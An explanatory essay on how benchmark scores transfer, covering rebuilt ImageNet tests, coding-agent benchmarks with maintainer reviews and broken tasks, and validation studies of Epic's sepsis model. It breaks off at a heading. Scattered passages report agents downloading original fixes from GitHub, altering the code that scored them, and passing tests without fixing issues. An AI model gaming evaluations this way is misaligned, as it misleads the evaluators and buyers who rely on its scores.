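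Separating the first two brackets takes results from many models. Later models tended to lose slightly less on the new photographs than earlier ones did, even though they came after more years of tuning on the old photographs. If tuning had inflated their scores, they should have lost more. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that the researchers rebuilt in the same way, the figure was about 1.7.

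This is strong evidence against the view that gains on the benchmark were mostly specific to it. It doesn't rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score by the same amount. Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why years of reusing the test set did so little damage. Researchers may have used it in a limited way that revealed little about individual photographs, or their models may have been so similar that choosing among them made little difference. The experiment does not favour either explanation.

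### How a small difference in photographs changed the scores

The fall came mainly from the second bracket, the difference between the recipes. Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, using ones that workers had selected more often. The main test set had an average selection frequency of 73%, and accuracy on it averaged 11.8 points below the original. At 85% accuracy was 3.2 points below, and at 93% it was 2.1 points above. All three sets had correct labels, so the 14-point difference came from the choice of selection frequency, which most readers of a score would never hear about.

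Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that even the matched set was harder than intended. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a photograph is. ImageNet's makers had already removed most unclear photographs, while the new pool still contained many. Suppose workers select clear photographs 90% of the time and unclear ones 60% of the time, and that 80% of the original photographs are clear but only 20% of the new pool. A photograph selected by 8 out of 10 workers then has an expected true selection frequency of about 86% if it is an original and 69% if it is new. Matching the two on their observed frequency therefore pairs an easier photograph with a harder one, which is another case of regressional Goodhart.

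Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photograph and found an average frequency of 85% for the originals and 81% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, of the average 11.7-point fall remained unexplained. The correction relies on a statistical model, but a second method left 4.6 points unexplained, so most of the fall probably came from harder photographs. The remainder could be overfitting or some other difference between the sets.

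### Accuracy on the items and accuracy on the population

The word "accuracy" covers two quantities here. PNASNet's 82.9% is an exact count for one fixed set of photographs. As an estimate of its accuracy on the population they came from, the same figure has a margin of error. For n independently drawn items and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

PNASNet's 72.2% on 10,000 new photographs has a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way. With only 100 photographs, the margin would be almost 9 points, and small differences between models would mean very little.

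A narrow interval can still mislead, because it accounts only for random sampling error within one population. PNASNet's accuracy interval was 82.5 to 83.2% on the old test and 71.3 to 73.1% on the new one. Both may be correct, since the two tests sample populations that differ in how clearly photographs show their objects. A user's own photographs form a third population, which neither interval describes. Testing on more photographs collected the same way would narrow an interval without bringing it closer to the model's accuracy on the user's photographs.

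### Why the order held

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the order survives, though they stress that it may not be the true explanation. Each photograph has a difficulty and each model has a skill, s. If the difficulties follow a bell-shaped curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell-shaped curve that lies below x. A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers every model's accuracy but leaves the most skilled model on top. If the variance stays the same, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every model. A fall of 0.34 turns PNASNet's 82.9% into 72.9% and AlexNet's 56.5% into 43.0%, and it reproduces all eight new scores in the table to within about a point.

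Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern well beyond rebuilt test sets. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, on the scale the formula suggests. The points often fell close to a straight line, which they named *accuracy on the line*. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models tested on the rebuilt set, and for 98% when models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 were tested on images from 2016 to 2018. For animal photographs from cameras in new locations, it accounted for 88% among models first trained on ImageNet but only 54% among the others.

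Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) ran the most extreme test in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but with entirely different categories, using software to select web images by their captions, without human labelling. They retrained nine well-known model designs from scratch, with an equal tuning budget for each. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60%, compared with 57 to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs finished in the same order. This shows that rankings of designs can hold across very different data if each design is trained on the new data. The experiment did not test whether already trained models keep their order on new data, and a buyer usually has a model that someone else has trained.

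### Where the ranking breaks

The skill model assumes that the same inputs are hard for all models, but this assumption fails when models rely on different cues. Miller and colleagues found an example in models that detect tumours in microscope images of breast tissue. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models that were about 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

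Models with the same design and training data can still behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* when it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of one ImageNet design, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies all scored close to 75.9% on the usual test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the usual test was of little help in predicting its score on these. The increase in variation was much smaller on photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, where the standard deviation was only about twice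 that on comparable ordinary photographs.

The same group trained ten copies of a model to detect diabetic eye disease. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. The new-camera set had only 287 images, but a statistical test suggested that its small size did not explain the extra variation. A clinic with that camera could not have used the standard test to choose among the ten copies.

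These results are compatible with accuracy on the line. A line fitted to models that score between 21% and 83% can be very accurate and still be useless for comparing models that differ by a tenth of a point. Buyers often have to choose between models with similar scores.

Label errors also make the ranking of the best models less informative. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' scores on the original labels with their scores on corrected labels. The two scores rose together among weaker models but were less closely related among the best ones, some of which already matched the corrected labels better than the original labels did.

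The ranking can even reverse when a model relies on a *spurious correlation*, a link in the training data that does not hold elsewhere, such as cows usually being photographed on grass. Suppose that one model recognises cows by shape and is right 90% of the time everywhere. A second relies on the background and beats the first on ordinary photographs, 95% to 90%, but is right only 20% of the time when the cows are on a beach. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make accuracy on new data fall as test accuracy rises.

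Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that researchers see the line so often partly because most popular datasets for studying such shifts don't change spurious correlations in ways that would hurt the models relying on them. If so, the many straight lines are weak evidence about the cases where rankings are most likely to reverse.

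An average score can also conceal reversals. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard shifted test sets for groups of images on which models with higher test accuracy did worse. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test set. Because the researchers searched specifically for reversals, their results show that large ones exist but not how often a typical user would meet one.

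### A ranking cannot show that a system is good enough

Quanta Magazine reports that Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems who has written a new book on benchmarks, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". His research with colleagues suggests how a mistake could have made the field. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) write that absolute scores often change with minor changes in the data, while rankings on older benchmarks have carried over surprisingly well. Researchers deciding which design to develop next mainly need to know which is better, so ImageNet could guide them well even though its scores did not hold elsewhere.

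Approving a system requires knowing whether it meets a threshold, which a ranking of the candidates doesn't show. Suppose a clinic will use an eye-screening model only if it misses at most 5% of diseased eyes. In published tests, three models miss 3%, 5% and 8%. With the clinic's own camera, they miss 9%, 12% and 17%. The published ranking still holds, but the clinic should reject all three models because each misses more than 5%.

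Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes two uses of a score. A score used as a compass helps developers improve a system, and if it misleads them, they lose mainly their own time. A score used as a certificate tells outsiders that they can trust the system, and if it is wrong, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the testing. A company can often run a small trial before committing, but a regulator may have to decide on the evidence available before release.

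Accuracy on the line offers a possible way to estimate the level. If the clinic had tried several older models with its own camera, it could fit a line and use a new model's published score to predict its accuracy there. This takes fewer measurements than fully testing every model, but some must still be made at the clinic. It also assumes that the new model follows the line, and the results for tissue and eye images make that doubtful in medicine.

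### Rankings of language models and agents

The evidence for language models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 models. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 when two orders agree no more than expected by chance. The average was 0.52, so, ignoring ties, two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. Benchmarks on the same subject agreed only slightly more, with a τ of 0.55 for mathematics.

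One likely cause is unequal preparation. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) points out that developers can lawfully train models on material resembling a benchmark's tasks. Developers do this to different degrees, so a ranking partly reflects how much each model was prepared. Zhang and colleagues removed much of this difference by giving every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. Average agreement rose to 0.76, meaning that about 88% of model pairs were ranked in the same order, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

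Equal preparation may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that current benchmarks create a competition with no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing strategy. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test creates one stable outcome, which ranks models by their underlying quality.

The result is more useful to someone who plans to train a model further for a particular job than to someone who will use it as released, because the extra training changes the model being ranked. The study covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it is weak evidence about the largest current systems. It also compared different benchmarks, which is a harder test than comparing a benchmark with a fresh version of itself. Language-model rankings might therefore change less if a benchmark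 were rebuilt the way ImageNet was than an agreement of 0.52 suggests.

Results for *agents*, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, call for more caution. Koyejo cites work from 2026 in which agents could score points without completing the task, and correcting for faulty tasks would change the rankings. Nearly half of widely used AI benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. Coding agents allow a more direct check, because a software project's maintainers can judge work that has already passed the project's tests.

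## Coding agents: passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project's files, runs commands and edits the code. Many open-source projects keep their code on the website GitHub, where anyone can report a problem (an *issue*) or propose a change to the code (a *pull request*). The project's *maintainers* review each proposed change and decide whether to *merge* it (add it to the project).

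Each task in SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, is an issue that developers had already resolved in one of 12 Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a change. The scoring software then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after a correct fix, so a failure there means that the change has broken something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

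In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that looked fair. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became the usual measure of coding ability in announcements of new models. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmark scores had also become a routine part of choosing a model to buy.

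In a real project, an issue stays open until a maintainer accepts the change. A buyer could easily overlook this and take a score of 60% to mean that the agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues.

### How maintainers judged changes that passed

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two standards in a March 2026 study. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, which supply 95 of the 500 tasks. Two maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one works on Sphinx, a documentation generator; and one works on pytest, a testing tool. The changes came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and four Anthropic models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

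The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes on GitHub without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected, and used the 31 failing changes to check that assumption. Those 31 covered 27 issues, and the maintainers considered a failing change valid for only one of them. The maintainers worked as they normally would, except that they ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents. They did this because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper tests.

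Reviewers also disagree with each other and with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Many of the rejections probably concerned small points, since the maintainers rated about 85% of these changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by the human one:

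adjusted merge rate = share of AI changes accepted ÷ 0.68.

A model with 34% of its changes accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50%. The test scores don't need this adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The gap before adjustment was 34.9 points. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an average merge rate of about 23% before adjustment and 33% after. The maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the changes that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human changes.

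The adjustment makes sense if maintainers reject good work at the same rate whoever wrote it. Its main weakness is that the 68% human acceptance rate is based on only 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points if the human rate were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. Some maintainers may also have recognised changes that their project had already merged, which would raise the human rate and make the gap look too large. Even a 16-point gap would be enough to mislead a buyer who took the score literally.

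### Why maintainers rejected the changes

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other parts of the code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had far more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its changes passed the tests without properly resolving the issue. The share accepted hardly rose with Claude 4 Opus, although many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's improvement was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 did substantially worse than the Claude models.

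A rejection for poor style is less serious than one for a bug, because a maintainer can ask for a tidier version. How much style matters also depends on who will use the code. Someone who needs a script for one afternoon may not care about naming conventions, so the test score could be a better guide for that person than for the maintainers of scikit-learn.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points and the trend rests on five models. When METR kept only the models that led the benchmark at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn tasks, the gap appeared to shrink. A gap measured in points can also widen without any decline in the quality of the work that passes. If the adjusted merge rate were always 58% of the test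 score, the gap would be about 17 points at a score of 40% and 34 points at 80%.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise a change after a review, so METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks that normally run on each change, because these no longer worked on such old versions of the code. The study used one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its figures describe agents from 2024 and 2025.

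### Faults inside the benchmarks

By the time the study appeared, OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%), which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

Two kinds of fault in the tests make scores too low. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, a solution to one task about the code checker pylint had to contain a function called "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. The original change for one such task fixed three issues, and the benchmark tested all three but described only one.

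Contamination makes scores too high. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about the tasks, and each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, along with the later software version that introduced it.

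OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published by OpenAI, then reported a similar audit, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026. AI agents supervised by humans classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and engineers in a separate review classed 34.1% as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

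If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% high score must come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little of the requested feature. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers named most often. In other broken tasks, a model may guess an unstated requirement or remember it from training.

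Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. It would list the results of manual reviews, the unstated requirements that tests depend on, the steps taken against leakage, and a separate score for any cleaner subset of the benchmark. OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders cannot recalculate older scores to exclude the broken tasks.

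### Bad measurement and failure to transfer

Better tests would solve only part of the problem that METR found. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a score's external validity from its *internal validity*, meaning whether it reflects the agent's capability. Internal validity fails when an agent inflates its score by finding the answer online. Even when the score is accurate, the agent may be of little use to a maintainer because its code is correct but unreadable.

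The maintainers' rejections include both kinds. Some changes passed the tests without resolving the issue, and more thorough tests could have caught them. Others worked but ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not measure. The tests had measured correctness accurately in those cases, so repairing the tests would not close that part of the gap.

A final score does not show which problem occurred, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading the *logs*, the record of what an agent received, did and produced. Logs have shown agents copying a fix from a project's later history and altering the code that scored them. They have also shown good agents failing because a tool was missing or the scoring was too strict. On τ-Bench Airline, which simulates an airline's customer service, faulty and ambiguous tasks made the researchers' measure of reliability over five attempts understate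 leading agents' abilities by nearly 50%.

Copying can be very common when the setup allows it. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) at first let agents use the web while working on SWE-bench Verified. In 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the original fix from GitHub, which nobody could have known from the pass rates alone. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' access to everything except the model.

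Reading logs takes time, so evaluators often use another AI model to search them, and that model can make mistakes. The amount of checking needed depends on the claim. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes a database, but estimating how often agents cheat requires a method that misses few cases and raises few false alarms.

### How much the harness matters

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, observes that people commonly evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. Such a system includes a harness, which supplies prompts and tools and controls what gets dropped when a conversation grows too long. In one earlier comparison cited by Liu and Han, the scores of five harnesses running the same model differed by as much as 27.4 points. But one harness there scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with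 a complete one, so some of the spread came from how well the researchers had connected each harness.

Scores can also differ by chance, by up to 6 points across ten runs of the same model in the same harness on SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with that of running the same one again. They tested seven models in three widely used harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single tool for running commands.

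On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning with the same harness changed the same share. On a set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2), and no harness was best for every model.

Some pairings of model and harness were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set. The model's replies were hitting a length limit, and OpenCode did not let it continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. A company that chose a harness from results with one model could therefore pick the wrong one for another model. The choice of harness also changed the cost, by less than 10% for some models but by a factor of three to four for another.

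Small samples make many published comparisons hard to interpret. With 45 tasks, researchers would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while with 445 tasks they would detect a difference of 5 points about four times in five. Scores are also hard to compare over time because evaluators improve their harnesses. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group whose runs METR had used significantly upgraded its harness for the benchmark in February 2026. A higher score after that date may be partly due to the upgrade.

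### Scoring whether a change is fit to merge

Another response is to put the maintainers' standards into the benchmark. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, did this in June 2026 with FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers built from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent has to infer much of what the maintainer wants.

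The maintainer of each project writes a list of criteria and marks some as *blockers*, which a change must meet to be merged. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Tests check whether the code works, and an AI model judges qualities such as readability. Further checks look for changes to unrelated files and run the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. If the agent chose a different function name from the maintainer's, software can adapt the tests to that name, which avoids the fault in the pylint task.

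One task asks for a new function to print all of the program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was the same, but the code would go wrong if someone later changed where warnings are sent. Lu and colleagues count this as a failure, and SWE-bench's scoring would probably have missed it.

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on the full set. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version that followed on 27 October, with larger changes and more blockers. The table compares models on this version and version 1.1.

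| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Every score fell, by 9 to 27 points, but 24 of the 28 pairs of models kept their order. This fits Hardt's argument that rankings carry over better than absolute scores. Three of the four reversals involve SWE-2, which dropped from third to sixth.

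A score of 45.5% does not mean that a model wrote acceptable changes for 45.5% of the tasks, since a change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. Maintainers also don't review each change, so the score depends on how well criteria written in advance match what a maintainer would decide. METR's reviewers rejected nearly a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged, which suggests that no list of criteria could match maintainers' decisions exactly. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, but this also stops outsiders from checking them.

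Results still measure a model and its harness together. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin among the harnesses used to produce the scores. It also notes that a run scores zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution.

### Evidence from developers' own work

A change that a maintainer would merge may still not save anyone time. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers were slower when they used AI tools from early 2025. At the time, the best models could resolve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

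METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes newer data suggesting that recent models materially speed developers up instead of slowing them down. It also calls the trial's method unreliable for measuring the size of the speedup. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work faster. Suppose AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other six. If the developer withholds the four faster tasks, the trial will find no effect.

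Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure. A task might take 40 minutes by hand and an hour with an agent, but a developer running three agents at once could finish three tasks in that hour. METR is changing the design of these studies and exploring alternatives, including automated analysis of agents' logs. The early trial may well have been accurate for its developers and tools, but working habits changed within about a year.

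On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared the GitHub activity of 297 of these users with that of 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of changes merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary model upgrades, the share changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

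The title claims more than this evidence supports. In a sample of 2,019 changes, developers had merged 95% of their own changes themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so most of these merges were not the independent judgement that METR had asked for. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already merging 92.7% of their changes within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only about 7 points. Developers may also have used the stronger model for harder problems, which a count of merges would not show. Hua found that developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more changes a week than those who did not, but the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%, so a useful gain is still possible. The results do show that an 11-point lead on the benchmark did not produce a large rise in merged changes for these developers.

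An employer can avoid some of these problems by trying the models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave real tasks from Epoch AI to six models, including the two that lead the group's index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Another employer might get a different result, but for Epoch AI the trial is more direct evidence than any public score, because it used Epoch AI's own tasks and standard.

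## The Epic sepsis model: one prediction tool in different hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so doctors often cannot tell who is developing it. Epic Systems supplies electronic medical records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a tool that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from those records and alerts staff. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it.

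The first version of the Epic sepsis model was a *logistic regression*, a formula that gives each item in a patient's record, such as a laboratory result or a medication order, a fixed weight and turns the total into a risk score. The model recalculated this score, from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes and alerted staff when it reached a threshold. Each hospital chose its own threshold, though Epic suggested one between 5 and 8. Epic had developed the formula on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

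### Epic's figures and the 2021 validation

Two measures recur in studies of the tool. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis for whom it raises an alert. This depends on the alert threshold, because a hospital that alerts at a lower score catches more cases but also gets more false alarms. The *area under the curve*, or AUC, covers all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. An AUC of 0.63 means that the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 63% of such pairs, not that the tool is right about 63% of patients.

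Epic's internal documents gave the model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it independently at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations, and at the hospital's threshold of 6 the model missed 1,709 of the cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, but only 12% of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

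Doctors recognised many cases without the tool. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that about 60% of the patients the tool missed still received antibiotics in time. The tool also flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Epic said in a statement, reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the tool was meant to find patients like these, whom staff might otherwise have missed. These 183 patients are a fair measure of what the tool could have added, but it raised alerts in about 38 hospitalisations for each of them, and an alert would not have guaranteed earlier treatment.

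### How the definition of sepsis changes the score

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But he objected that billing practices vary between hospitals and that clinicians miss some cases of sepsis, so Epic's definition did not capture what a hospital needs to know.

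This is a problem of construct validity, and its effect can be large. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's tool on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. They compared the same scores with three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which is common in research, and 0.85 under the CDC's definition for public-health surveillance. The number of encounters that counted as sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. The patients and software were the same, so the 0.09 difference in AUC came entirely from the choice of definition.

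### Predictors that reflect doctors' suspicion

The first version used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an order could raise the score after someone had already noticed the problem. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) returned to Michigan Medicine to measure the effect of such clues. Their paper, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020 and calculated the tool's accuracy three times, discarding more of the later scores each time.

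| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

"Signs of treatment" were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria. Most of the accuracy in the first row came from scores calculated after doctors suspected sepsis, when a warning is of little use. A hospital that read only that row would mistake the model for an excellent early warning system.

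Part of the fall came instead from the record containing less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any tool. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they kept only scores from before treatment. The AUC of Epic's tool fell from 0.62 to 0.47. This larger fall fits the suspicion that Epic's tool relied on doctors' behaviour, but the comparison model's fall suggests that a good part of it would have occurred without that reliance.

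Timing was also a problem in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments there in 2023. The tool's sensitivity was 41.5% over the whole hospital stay but only 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

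### Patient mix and the alert threshold

Some of the variation remains when researchers use the same definition everywhere. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The first version of the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are already very ill. That would make Michigan Medicine, which treats many complicated cases, a difficult place to use the model.

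Epic's main reply in 2021 was that hospitals have to tune the tool before using it. It said the study's threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team willing to check many patients, and that attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about false alarms. However, 6 was within the range Epic recommended, and the tool already missed two-thirds of cases at that threshold. Raising the threshold would have made it miss more, and could not have changed the AUC of 0.63, which does not depend on the threshold.

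Epic also pointed to better results at Prisma Health in South Carolina. Cull, Brevetta and Gerac (2023), in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, reported an AUC of 0.83 there and a sensitivity of 86% at a threshold of 5. These figures match Epic's, but the study also defined sepsis by diagnosis codes, so it is weak evidence that the tool would do as well under Michigan's definition. After the hospital switched the alerts on, mortality among high-scoring patients who had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. That would be a large benefit if the alerts caused it, but the study compared two periods at one hospital. Dutta and colleagues note that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no additional patients survived.

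### Epic's second version

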